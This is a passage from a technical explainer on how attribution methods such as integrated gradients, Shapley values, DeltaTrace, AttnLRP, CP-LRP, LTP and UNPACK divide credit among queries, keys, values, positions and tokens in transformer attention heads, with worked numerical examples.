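In a real attention head, queries and keys come from tokens, so researchers usually choose a baseline for the tokens and let the network compute the baseline query and key. A common choice is an embedding of zeros, which *Noiser* (2025) uses for integrated gradients. A zero embedding need not produce a zero query or key, because the projections can include biases, which are learned constants added after the matrix multiplication. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) gives BERT's query as $W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and its key as $W_K x_i + b_K$, which reduce to $b_Q$ and $b_K$ when $x_i$ is zero. In a head with one coordinate and biases of 1 and 2, a zero embedding would give the baseline (1, 2) and shares of 6 and 4. Many models also normalize each vector and then add another learned constant, so a vector of zeros does not stay zero. Two researchers can therefore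 both report a "zero baseline" but divide the same score differently, because one set the embedding to zero and the other set the query and key to zero.

A zero embedding is also unlike any input the model received in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary next-token language models never learn a state that represents absence, so zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore tokens that have been replaced by a special mask token. It therefore learns to handle positions without information, and they use the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients.

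The model is familiar with the mask token used as the baseline, but not with every point on the path from it. Integrated gradients blends the mask's embedding with the actual token's embedding, and these blends don't correspond to any token. The intermediate points don't affect the shares for a single product, but they can for a whole network. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it only switches tokens between masked and present.

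*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four baselines for the language model RoBERTa, which fill the word positions with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the mean of the model's input embeddings. Each keeps the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so those tokens receive no credit. The paper prefers baselines on which the model's output is close to zero, because the shares then sum to roughly the model's output on the text. With any other baseline, they sum to the difference between the outputs on the text and on the baseline, so they can't be read as parts of the output.

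These baselines answer different questions:

- A mask asks what the model gained from knowing which word was there.
- A mean embedding asks how the word differs from a typical one.
- A counterfactual token, meaning another real word in the same place, asks why the model responded to this word and not that one.

Suppose the baseline replaces "Sally" with "Mary" in the passage about Aunt Sally. If the key at that position mainly encodes that a name follows "Aunt", it hardly changes, so it gets almost no credit. Most of the credit goes to the value, which carries the name. This explains well why the model wrote "Sally" and not "Mary", but it doesn't explain how the head found the name. A mask baseline would probably change the key too, and so give it some credit.

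Some baselines preserve the format of the prompt. For models that read images and text, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps the tokens that structure the conversation but replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. The shares then describe what the user's content contributed, given the format. Other baselines follow convention. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a software library's default baseline for integrated gradients, and for a related method it replaces every token ID with 0. Which token has ID 0 depends on the model's vocabulary.

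Each word can also have its own baseline. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word's embedding at a time from a mask to its actual value, while the other words stay fixed. By completeness, the credit within that embedding sums to the effect of masking the word alone, which is leave-one-out with a mask. Added across words, these totals can overcount the output, as leave-one-out does for any product.

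Suzuki and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters inside a layer of BERT. They applied integrated gradients separately to the attention step and the feed-forward network that follows it, then compared the combined result with integrated gradients for the whole layer. For attention, they tried a baseline of zeros and one that fills every position with the vector from the position whose output they were explaining. The second baseline gave the best agreement. The agreement depended heavily on the baseline for attention but only slightly on the baseline for the feed-forward network.

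With the copied vectors, as with the baseline (3, 0), the query comes from a vector that does not change, so neither it nor anything else at that position gets credit. Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate the missing share separately, from either the zero-baseline result or the attention weight, and rescale the other shares to restore the total. Their test measures whether two calculations are consistent, so it doesn't show which baseline best represents absence.

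### Averaging over several baselines

If no single baseline is clearly right, one can average the shares from several. *Noiser* includes one such method in its comparisons, Gradient SHAP, which draws baselines from a distribution and computes gradients at random points between them and the input.

For a product, the average has a simple form. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the means of the baseline queries and keys. Averaging the symmetric rule over the baselines gives

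$$\mathbb{E}[A_q] = (q - \bar q)\,\frac{k + \bar k}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q', k')$$

and the key loses the same half of the covariance. Averaging over baselines therefore differs from using the average baseline whenever the baseline queries and keys vary together. Take (0, 0) and (2, 4) as two equally likely baselines. The first gives shares of 6 and 6, and the second gives 4 and 0, so the averages are 5 and 3. The mean of the two baselines is (1, 2), which gives 6 and 4. The covariance is 2, so each averaged share is lower by 1.

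The averaged shares sum to the score at the input minus the average score over the baselines, which is $12 - 4 = 8$ here. This difference is reasonable to use if we want to explain why a score is higher than usual, but someone still has to decide which texts count as usual. The baselines (0, 4) and (2, 0) also have a mean of (1, 2), but they give average shares of 7 and 5.

### Two runs and average slopes

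In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the symmetric rule throughout an entire language model. They ask how much a prompt's tokens raised the probability of a fixed response. They run the model once on the original prompt and once on a reference prompt, in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token under study. The response and all other tokens stay the same. The quantity they divide is the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs.

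The method then works backward from this difference, as backpropagation does, but with different slopes. Backpropagation uses the tangent slope, which is the derivative at the original input, while DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input between the two runs. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. Multiplying the input change of 2 by the tangent slope at 3, which is 6, gives 12, while multiplying it by the secant slope, which is 4, gives exactly 8. If the input is the same in both runs, DeltaTrace uses the derivative.

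An operation with two changing inputs has no single secant slope, so Liang and colleagues divide the interaction term equally. For the matrix of attention weights $P$ and the matrix of values $V$, they write the change in the head's output as

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V$$

where $\Delta$ is the original run minus the reference run and a bar denotes the average of the two. The values get credit for their change times the average weights, and the weights get credit for their change times the average values. Queries and keys follow the same rule.

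Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 in the reference run to 0.8 in the original, and a one-coordinate value rises from 5 to 10. Their product rises from 1 to 8, an increase of 7. Using the average weight, the value gets $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ of the credit, and using the average value, the weight gets $7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.5$. Tangent slopes at the original run would give the value 4 and the weight 6, a total of 10, because they count the interaction term of 3 twice.

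To pass credit further back, the method multiplies slopes. If each unit of the head's output is worth 2 units of log-probability, the slope for the value is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the slope for the weight is $7.5 \times 2 = 15$. Multiplying each slope by the change gives 5 and 9, which sum to 14, exactly what the output's increase of 7 is worth. Every operation preserves the total in this way, including the softmax, for which Liang and colleagues derive a rule of their own. When the slopes reach the embeddings, each token's share is the dot product of its slope with the change in its embedding:

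$$A_i = m_i \cdot (e_i - e_i'), \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

Here $m_i$ is the slope at token $i$, $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are its original and reference embeddings, and $\Delta F$ is the measured difference in log-probability.

DeltaTrace takes two forward runs and one backward pass. Integrated gradients requires a gradient at many points along the path; *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used 20. The two methods agree on a single product but not in general on a whole network, because when the embeddings move in a straight line, the queries, keys and weights in later layers usually follow curves, and DeltaTrace uses only the endpoints of those curves.

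In DeltaTrace, the researcher chooses only the reference prompt, and the model computes the baseline for each of its internal products from that prompt. These internal baselines are rarely zero, so the splits are rarely even. The choice of reference prompt still matters. End-of-sequence tokens have a meaning of their own, and a prompt full of them is open to Madsen and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar inputs. Tokens that are the same in both prompts get no credit, even if they supply the queries that find the answer, so if the researcher masks a document but not the question about it, the document's tokens share the entire difference.

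### The baselines inside propagation rules

Relevance propagation seems to avoid these problems because the user never has to supply a baseline. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because that method needs one. The paper treats the baseline as a hyperparameter and points out that users have no criterion for choosing it, since in ordinary use nobody knows the correct explanation. It adds that hyperparameters had a huge effect on the quality of explanations in earlier work on images, and that the usual baseline of zero may not be the best.

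The objection is correct that the choice of baseline matters and is hard to check. Across the four baselines in the table, the query's share of the credit ranges from zero to more than 100%, and the rule satisfies the same axioms each time. But the propagation methods in that comparison also depend on a choice of baseline, which is built into their rules.

AttnLRP gives each factor in a product of two factors half the credit. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, which they choose because "zero is the absorbing element" of multiplication. Setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so all $N$ factors are equally necessary and each gets $1/N$ of the credit. This is the first row of the table.

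They also derive the rule without mentioning a baseline. A linear approximation of $3 \times 4$ at the actual input credits each factor with 12 and leaves a constant of −12. Splitting the constant equally gives each factor 6. However, this derivation divides the whole output of 12, which equals the change in output only if the starting output is zero. The equal split still needs a justification, because a baseline of (3, 0) also starts from an output of zero but would assign all of the −12 to the query.

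CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants. Under the symmetric rule, its division of credit is correct if the baseline keeps the attention weight at its actual value and sets the value vector to zero. For the product of weights and values, then, AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ in their baseline. AttnLRP compares the output with a state in which the attention weight and the value vector are both zero, while CP-LRP compares it with a state in which the head attends as before but the value vector is zero.

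No prompt can produce the first of these states at every position at once, because attention weights always sum to one. An advantage of using a whole prompt as the baseline is that a user can run the model on it and see what the model does. The built-in zeros are no less arbitrary, but they are more convenient because they are the same for every text and the user doesn't have to choose them.

Achtibat and colleagues also had to choose explicit baselines when they compared AttnLRP with other methods. For KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, they filled the missing parts of an image with 0.5 because 0 had given lower scores. The scores came from a test that removes the most important parts of an input and measures how the output changes. This test used a baseline of 0 for the removed parts.

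## Who shares the credit when one token enters a product twice

The rules so far assign credit to the query, the key and the value separately. But someone who asks why a language model gave an answer usually wants to know about tokens, and the token that a head reads from supplies both a key and a value. If the token attends to itself, it supplies the query too.

Take a head with one coordinate per token and no softmax or scaling. Let $a$ be the token at the position doing the reading and $b$ the token it reads from. Their contribution to the output is

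$$(w_Q a)(w_K b)(w_V b) = w\,a\,b^2$$

where $w$ is the product of the three learned weights. Doubling $b$ quadruples the output, so the function isn't multilinear in the tokens. Nor is it a sum of functions of one token each, so the uniqueness theorem of Sun and Sundararajan no longer applies. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both still satisfy the five axioms, but they now give different shares, and the axioms don't favor either.

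A repeated token causes no problem when the product has only two factors. When a token attends to itself, its score contains squares of single coordinates and products of two different coordinates. The squares are additive and the products are multilinear, so the theorem still applies. If the token's own value then multiplies that score, the result is $w\,a^3$, which depends only on that token, so the token gets all the credit. The difficult terms are those like $ab^2$, in which different tokens appear different numbers of times.

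### The exponent rule

Consider a general product of powers, $f(x) = x_1^{m_1} \cdots x_n^{m_n}$, with a baseline of zero. Let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. When every input has covered a fraction $t$ of the distance from the baseline, the product is $t^M f(x)$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ at that point, times $x_i$, is $m_i t^{M-1} f(x)$. Integrated gradients adds this up along the line:

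$$A_i = \int_0^1 m_i\,t^{M-1} f(x)\,dt = \frac{m_i}{M}\,f(x)$$

Each input's share is proportional to its exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give this derivation, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) stated the same rule two years earlier. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends it to expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Gradient times input gives $x_i$ a credit of $m_i f(x)$, so for these functions integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by $M$.

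The Shapley value gives each of the $n$ inputs $1/n$ of the output, whatever the exponents, because each input is equally often the last to be changed from its baseline.

For a product such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two inputs, while integrated gradients gives nearly all of it to the first. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split "unsophisticated" and prefer integrated gradients. Their preference makes sense if credit should measure sensitivity, because moving the first input 1% further from its baseline increases the output by about 170%, while doing the same to the second increases it by 1%. But returning either input to its baseline reduces the output to zero, so their preference makes less sense if credit should measure necessity.

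They also prove that a method's shares for such products can determine its shares for every analytic function. An analytic function equals its Taylor series, a usually infinite sum of products of powers of the inputs' changes from the baseline. Many networks are analytic, including those built from softmax and smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and smooth functions can approximate the ones that aren't. The result holds if the method is linear and its shares for longer and longer pieces of the series approach its shares for the whole function. The Shapley value also meets both conditions, since it uses the function's values at finitely many points. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can therefore disagree on an analytic function only because of products whose exponents are unequal.

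### A query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 4

Suppose token A supplies a query of 2, and token B supplies a key of 3 and a value of 4. Without a softmax or scaling, the output is $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions of the two embeddings that are present, so that the output is

$$f(a,b) = (2a)(3b)(4b) = 24\,a\,b^2$$

Integrated gradients moves $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1 together. Token A gets $\int_0^1 24t^2\,dt = 8$, and token B gets $\int_0^1 48t^2\,dt = 16$.

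With the two tokens as participants, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. If A is added first, the output stays at 0 until B is added, so B gets 24. If B is added first, A gets 24. Each token's average is 12.

If the query, key and value are treated as three separate participants, each comes last in a third of the orders and gets a credit of 8. Token A supplies one of the three, so its total is 8, and token B supplies the other two, so its total is 16.

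| Method | Participants | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Two tokens | 8 | 16 |
| Shapley value | Two tokens | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley value | Query, key and value | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Integrated gradients gives the same answer whether we start from tokens or from queries, keys and values. The query, key and value are linear in the embeddings here, so a straight line for the tokens is also a straight line for all three factors. When the three factors are separate participants, the function is multilinear and integrated gradients along this line matches the Shapley value. But combining the key and value into one participant, token B, changes the Shapley value, because B then enters the order once instead of twice.

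The size of the disagreement depends on the baseline. If the factors start at $q'$, $k'$ and $v'$, the Shapley value with tokens as participants gives A more than the three-way version does, by

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(q - q')(k - k')(v - v')$$

The three-way and token versions differ in A's credit by one sixth of the interaction term for all three factors, because the three-way version gives A a third of that term and the token version gives A half. They agree on everything else, since interactions between the key and value belong to B either way. With a zero baseline, the whole 24 is a three-way interaction, so the difference is 4.

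If the baseline leaves one factor unchanged, the two versions of the Shapley value agree. Suppose the query starts at 1 and the value at 2, but the key is 3 throughout. The output rises from 6 to 24, and both versions give each token 9. Replacing "Sally" with "Mary" may leave the key almost unchanged, in which case the choice of participants would hardly affect the credit for that head.

### Choosing the participants

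The best argument for dividing credit among tokens is that a person can add, remove or replace them in a prompt, but can't edit the prompt so that a word keeps its value and loses its key. If the question is which words the answer needed, states with B's key but not its value are irrelevant. Splitting the credit 12 and 12 is then reasonable, because the head produces nothing if either token is missing.

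The three-way division is more informative for researchers who study the model's internal workings, because they can change the key and value separately. It separates the credit B gets for being found from the credit it gets for the information it supplied. A single figure for B, whether 12 or 16, does not show this distinction, and neither did the attribution graphs with frozen attention weights in the Aunt Sally example.

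It is less clear whether to add the 8 for the key and the 8 for the value to get a score for token B. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare the Shapley value of a group of features with the sum of its members' Shapley values. They prove that the two agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group. An attention head violates the second condition because it multiplies quantities from different tokens. The two can still agree even when the second condition fails, as the example with an unchanged key shows.

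Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, which generally isn't a Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute. With 50 features in 5 groups, working directly with groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. They also say there is no gold standard for forming groups and that comparing several groupings may help.

Sun and Sundararajan recommended the opposite order in their advertising example, attributing to the separate prices first and then adding the results. The two recommendations don't conflict, because the advertiser's average price mixed real price changes with a change in the kind of clicks, whereas treating token B as one participant leaves its key and value unchanged. Adding the 8 and 8 therefore needs a different justification, such as the view that a token with two roles deserves credit for both.

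Integrated gradients needs only the function of the tokens, not a list of roles, to reach 8 and 16. Its figures also reflect how sensitive the output is to the size of each embedding, since a 1% increase in B's raises the output by about 2% and a 1% increase in A's raises it by 1%. But this sensitivity depends on how we measure size. If we describe B by $c = b^2$ instead of $b$, the function becomes $24ac$ and integrated gradients gives 12 and 12. The Shapley value stays the same because it is unaffected by any rescaling that preserves order, as Sun and Sundararajan note.

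The network computes queries, keys and values from vectors by matrix multiplication, which gives some reason to use the embedding's own scale. This reason is weaker for words than for quantities such as brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that between a black image and a photograph, integrated gradients passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, while the Shapley value mixes black pixels with original ones. The dimmer versions seem more natural for images, but words have no comparable partial versions.

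### Position as a participant

A token's position also affects attention. Many language models, including the Llama family, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position before the model takes their dot product. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves that the resulting score stays the same if both positions shift by the same amount. Position therefore affects the score through the distance and order of the two tokens, so a method that gives positional credit to individual tokens has to divide this shared credit between them.

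For a fixed text, each rotation is a constant matrix, like $W_Q$. Attribution methods normally pass credit straight through it to the query or key. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that relevance propagation loses important information this way. Their method treats each input as a token and a position, with a separate positional part for each layer. When relevance reaches a rotated query or key, the even split for products sends half to the rotation, where it stays with that layer's positional part, and half to the query or key before rotation. To score a token, they add the positive relevance of its embedding and of all its positional parts.

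Bakish and colleagues' claim that relevance goes missing is clearest for models that add a position vector to each token's embedding. Relevance propagation divides the credit for a sum in proportion to its terms, so the position vector receives a share. Discarding that share means the tokens' shares no longer add up to the output. The researchers found that the positional share made up 9% to 22% of all relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier.

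A method with an explicit baseline need not lose any credit. If the baseline changes only the tokens and not their positions, the tokens' shares sum to the full change in output, and position gets zero. Rotary encoding doesn't cause a loss in relevance propagation either, because all the credit can pass through a constant rotation.

Bakish and colleagues use a different argument for positional encodings that act inside attention. They construct a two-token model in which all queries and keys are zero and every value is the same constant, so the output depends only on a term for the distance between the tokens. Ordinary relevance propagation gives both tokens zero, and Bakish and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful. But changing either token would leave the output the same, so zero is the right share for the tokens' content, and the explanation lacks only a share for position.

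Giving position a share of the score requires choosing a baseline for it. For example, if the query is $(3, 0)$, the key is $(4, 0)$, and their relative position rotates one by 60 degrees with respect to the other, the score before scaling falls from 12 to 6. The half-and-half rule gives position 3 of the 6, a positive share, even though the rotation lowered the score. With a baseline of a zero query, a zero key and no rotation, the three-participant Shapley value gives the query and key 4 each and position −2. The signs differ because the half-and-half rule implicitly compares the rotation with a matrix of zeros, which isn't a rotation for any position.

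*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) studies models that control robots, using explicit baselines for position. It keeps the unrotated queries and keys fixed and compares the normal rotations with no rotation and with shifted positions. The shift moves the first and last of 50 positions onto the two middle tokens. Attention was following position if it moves to those tokens, and content if it stays with the original end tokens.

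Bakish and colleagues tested their method by altering inputs in order of relevance and measuring how the model's output changed. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, one of their error measures fell from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52 with their method. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, it fell from 66.4 to 61.3, and on next-token prediction in Wikipedia text, from 41.7 to 40.5. The method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the image tests that removed the most relevant parts first, though by no more than about 1.2 points.

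Positional relevance alone scored 61.0 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly better than the combined score. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. However, their positional scores are half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, so they also contain information about content. The results also depend on how the scores are added up. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive relevance separately from each layer, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for the film reviews. The gains are real, but these tests can't separate the benefit of crediting position from the benefit of that step.

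*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the effect of position by shuffling the input. It estimates what each token contributes at every possible position, with the other tokens in random order. The average over positions measures the token's value, and the slope from early to late positions measures the effect of moving it. In the paper's example, hats are worth 3 each, but only if they are drawn after a bag. If three hats come before the bag, the sequence is worth nothing, so ordinary Shapley values are zero for every item. OrdShap gives the hats and the bag credit for what they would contribute in other orders. This suits hospital records, where a test result may mean something different on the first day than on the fifth. For a language model, though, most shuffled sentences are as unlike the training data as an embedding of zeros.

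### Other routes and deeper layers

Even after we fix the participants and baseline, the path still matters. In the example with an output of $24ab^2$, suppose that when A has covered a fraction $t$ of its change, B has covered $t^p$. Then A's share is

$$\int_0^1 24\,t^{2p}\,dt = \frac{24}{2p+1}$$

With $p = 1$, the path is the straight line, and A gets 8. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, B stays ahead of A along the path, and A gets 12, as in the Shapley value over tokens. As $p$ goes from zero to infinity, A's share falls from 24 to 0, so path methods allow nearly any division here, as they did for a query and a key.

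The rules that produce the 8/16 and 12/12 splits both give B more credit as B's embedding grows, so both meet Friedman and Moulin's requirement that a participant's share not fall when its own demand rises. That requirement therefore can't be used to choose between them.

The model can also bend the path by normalizing each vector before computing queries, keys and values. As the embeddings scale up from zero, the normalized vector of a token with a large embedding then approaches its full size sooner than that of a token with a small one.

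In later layers, a query or key depends on many tokens, because earlier heads have already moved information between positions. Suppose an earlier layer has left the sum of two token vectors, $x_1 + x_2$, at one position. If that position attends to itself and all the learned weights are 1, the output without a softmax is $(x_1 + x_2)^3$. This is the function Sundararajan and Najmi used to compare the two methods, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. The exponent rule explains their figures:

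| Term | Amount | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| $3x_1^2 x_2$ | 75 | 50 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
| $3x_1 x_2^2$ | 15 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

Without a softmax, each attention layer can triple the degree of the function, so after two layers a single term may contain nine factors. Integrated gradients divides each term according to how many of those factors each token supplies, while the Shapley value over tokens depends only on which tokens appear in the term.

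Depth can change even the split of $3 \times 4$. Suppose an earlier head computes the query of 3 as a product of three factors, while the key of 4 comes directly from an embedding. As all the tokens move in a straight line from zero, the key grows as $4t$ but the query grows as $3t^3$. The query's share of the score is then

$$\int_0^1 4t \cdot 9t^2\,dt = 9$$

and the key gets 3. The query accounts for three of the four factors in the score, and it gets three quarters of the credit. To get 6 and 6, one has to make the query and key themselves the participants and move both in a straight line from zero, whatever the tokens behind them do.

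## Propagation rules that treat each product separately

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the query and the key as the inputs that can receive credit for an attention score, regardless of how earlier layers produced them. It starts from the model's output score for one answer, such as a language model's score for a candidate next word before scores are converted to probabilities. Local rules then pass this score back through the model, one operation at a time, until it reaches the tokens. If a quantity feeds several operations, its credit is the sum of what it receives from each.

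The method assigns credit to every internal quantity in a single backward pass. But each rule uses only the inputs and outputs of one operation, so a rule that is fair for one product may be unfair for a chain of products.

### From sums to products

Passing credit back through a linear layer is easy, because each output is a sum. If $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, each input gets credit in proportion to the term it contributes:

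$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R(z_j)$$

Here $R$ stands for credit, which this literature calls relevance. Suppose two inputs of 3 and 2 have weights of 4 and −1. The terms are 12 and −2, so the output is 10. If the output's credit is 20, the inputs get 24 and −4. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A bias gets a share of the credit as if it were another input. An activation function with a single input passes all its credit to that input.

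If the credit of each $z_j$ equals $z_j$ times the derivative of the output score with respect to $z_j$, then $z_j$ cancels in the formula, and the credit of $x_i$ equals $x_i$ times the derivative of the score with respect to $x_i$. The rule therefore gives the same shares as gradient times input, regardless of the number or arrangement of linear layers.

Ali and colleagues used this connection to find where gradient times input fails in a transformer. They rewrote the method as a local rule and checked, one operation at a time, whether the credit going in equals the credit coming out. In attention heads, they found the extra covariance term described earlier.

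They found the opposite error in normalization layers, which subtract the mean from a set of numbers and divide by the standard deviation. Doubling the numbers leaves the result unchanged, so the operation has degree 0, and by Euler's theorem gradient times input assigns a total credit of zero. Programs add a small constant to the divisor, so a tiny fraction of the credit remains.

Ali and colleagues propose treating both the attention weights and the divisor in normalization as constants. They compared the total credit with the output score on individual examples, using one transformer trained to classify film reviews and another for handwritten digits. With both changes, the totals were close to the scores, and they attribute the remaining gaps to bias terms. With plain gradient times input, the totals for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

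Treating the divisor as a constant is less controversial than treating attention weights as constants, and AttnLRP does it too. In a standard language model, the divisor at each position comes from that position's own vector, so freezing it can't take credit away from another token. Freezing an attention weight can take credit away from other tokens because the weight also depends on their positions' vectors.

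### Freezing the attention weights

CP-LRP applies the rule for linear layers to the product of attention weights and values, treating the attention weights as the fixed weights. If one value contributes 16 and another contributes −2 to an output of 14, the first gets a credit of 16. A programmer can implement this by treating the attention weights as constants when computing derivatives, then running gradient times input. The credits add up to the correct total because the head's output has degree 1 in the values when the attention weights are held constant.

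The idea comes from work on recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. Some of these networks multiply their signals by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a signal gets through. Researchers proposed the signal-take-all rule for these networks, which gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, freezing the attention weights is equivalent to this rule.

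With a zero baseline, freezing the attention weights divides the output in the same way as raising the weights first and then the values. This holds even when the queries and keys determine the weights through a softmax, because the output is zero for any weights when all the values are zero. CP-LRP therefore gives exactly this division for a single head without needing a rule for the softmax.

In the earlier example, token A supplies a query of 2, and token B supplies a key of 3 and a value of 4. With no softmax, the output is 24. Freezing the product of query and key assigns all 24 units of credit to the value, so A gets 0 and B gets 24.

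This order violates only one of the five axioms, Anonymity, so defending it requires a reason to treat weights and values differently. The usual reason is that the weights route information while the values carry the content. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* makes a similar distinction between control pathways and content pathways. An attention weight is a single positive number that multiplies a whole value vector, so it can scale the vector but can't change its direction. When a head copies the name "Sally", the name comes from the value vector, and the attention weight contains no information about it.

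This argument works well for one position, but a head adds up values from many positions. Suppose it reads from two positions with values of 5 and −5. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 4. With the weights reversed, it is −4. The queries and keys therefore determine the sign of the output, and if the values were longer vectors, they could also determine its direction. For the output of 4, CP-LRP assigns 4.5 to the first value and −0.5 to the second. But with equal weights, the same values would give an output of 0, so it would be just as reasonable to give all the credit for the 4 to the attention weights.

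Achtibat and colleagues also raise a practical objection. If no credit passes through the attention weights, researchers can't use the method to study the parts of the network that compute queries and keys.

Freezing the attention pattern is correct if we take the pattern as given, but hard to justify if we ask which tokens caused the output, because the tokens also caused the pattern.

### Halving the credit at each product

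AttnLRP gives the attention weights a share. Achtibat and colleagues handle the product of weights and values in two steps. Each coordinate $c$ of the head's output is a sum of terms $a_{ij} v_{jc}$, so the rule for linear layers divides the credit among the terms. Each term then splits its credit equally between its weight and its value:

$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_c \frac{a_{ij} v_{jc}}{2\,o_{ic}}\,R(o_{ic}), \qquad R(v_{jc}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_{jc}}{2\,o_{ic}}\,R(o_{ic})$$

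Suppose a head reads from two positions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and one-coordinate values of 10 and −5. The terms are 8 and −1, and the output is 7. If the output has a credit of 14, the terms get 16 and −2. Halving each term's credit gives 8 each to the larger weight and its value and −1 each to the smaller weight and its value, which still adds up to 14.

The same rule divides the credit for an attention score between the query and the key. Before that, AttnLRP needs a separate rule to pass credit back through the softmax.

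Earlier versions of LRP for attention lacked the 2 in the denominator. Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the linear rule to both factors without the 2 breaks conservation, as happened in versions from 2017 and 2021. Another 2021 version restored the total by rescaling the two factors' credit afterward. Halving, like freezing, has a precedent in recurrent networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points to a similar rule for customized gated networks.

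Attention multiplies the query by the key and then multiplies the result by the value, so AttnLRP applies its two-factor rule twice, splitting the credit equally each time. For a query, key and value of 2, 3 and 4, without a softmax, the value gets 12, and the query and the key get 6 each. An equal split in one step would give each factor 8.

### Choosing other weights for the three paths

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) lets the user choose how to divide the credit. It starts with the vector whose dot product with the model's final state gives the score of the chosen word, and carries this vector backward through the network. At each head it computes three versions of the vector, which pass through the query, the key and the value, each with the other two held constant. It then multiplies the versions by weights that sum to one and adds them together. A token's credit is the dot product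 of its embedding with the vector that finally reaches it.

Each of the three paths, taken alone, gives its factor the full 24, as gradient times input does. The weights reduce the total to 24. LTP's default weights of 0.25 for the query, 0.25 for the key and 0.5 for the value give 6, 6 and 12, the same split as halving twice. Setting the value's weight to 1 gives the same split as CP-LRP. The default comes from tests of several settings and the wish to balance control and content, not from an axiom. Some credit disappears at the softmax, as in AttnLRP.

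Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, weights the query, key and value paths equally and keeps them separate. It first divides a head's credit among the positions the head reads from, according to how much each contributed to the output. It then splits each position's credit into thirds, one for each path. The query, key and value are computed from vectors that are sums of the original embedding and the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so each third can go to those earlier parts in proportion to what they added.

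UNPACK also records which path the credit took, so it can distinguish a part of the network that helped a head find a position from a part that supplied what the head read there. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier experiments had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name. Among the sources of credit, these suppressing heads had a median rank of 1 on the query path and 10 on the key path, a difference that a single score for each head would not have shown.

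Chen and colleagues state that UNPACK conserves total credit except for the effect of a "soft floor" on the denominators, but that effect can be large. Suppose two earlier parts add 6 and −4 to a sum that has a credit of 10. The ordinary rule divides by the sum, 2, and assigns credits of 30 and −20. To prevent such large numbers from growing layer by layer, UNPACK doesn't let the denominator fall below 80% of the terms' total absolute value, which is 8 here. The credits become 7.5 and −5, so three quarters of the total is lost. Some credit is lost whenever terms with the opposite sign to the sum make up more than a tenth of the total absolute value.

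UNPACK also leaves out biases, and it divides each token's credit by the total positive credit. Its token scores are therefore useful for comparing tokens, but they don't satisfy completeness as shares of the output.

For a single product of 2, 3 and 4 without a softmax, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | Query (2) | Key (3) | Value (4) | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP: freeze the weights | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
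| AttnLRP: halve, with query and key multiplied first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| AttnLRP: halve, with key and value multiplied first | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| LTP with its default weights | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| UNPACK: equal thirds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

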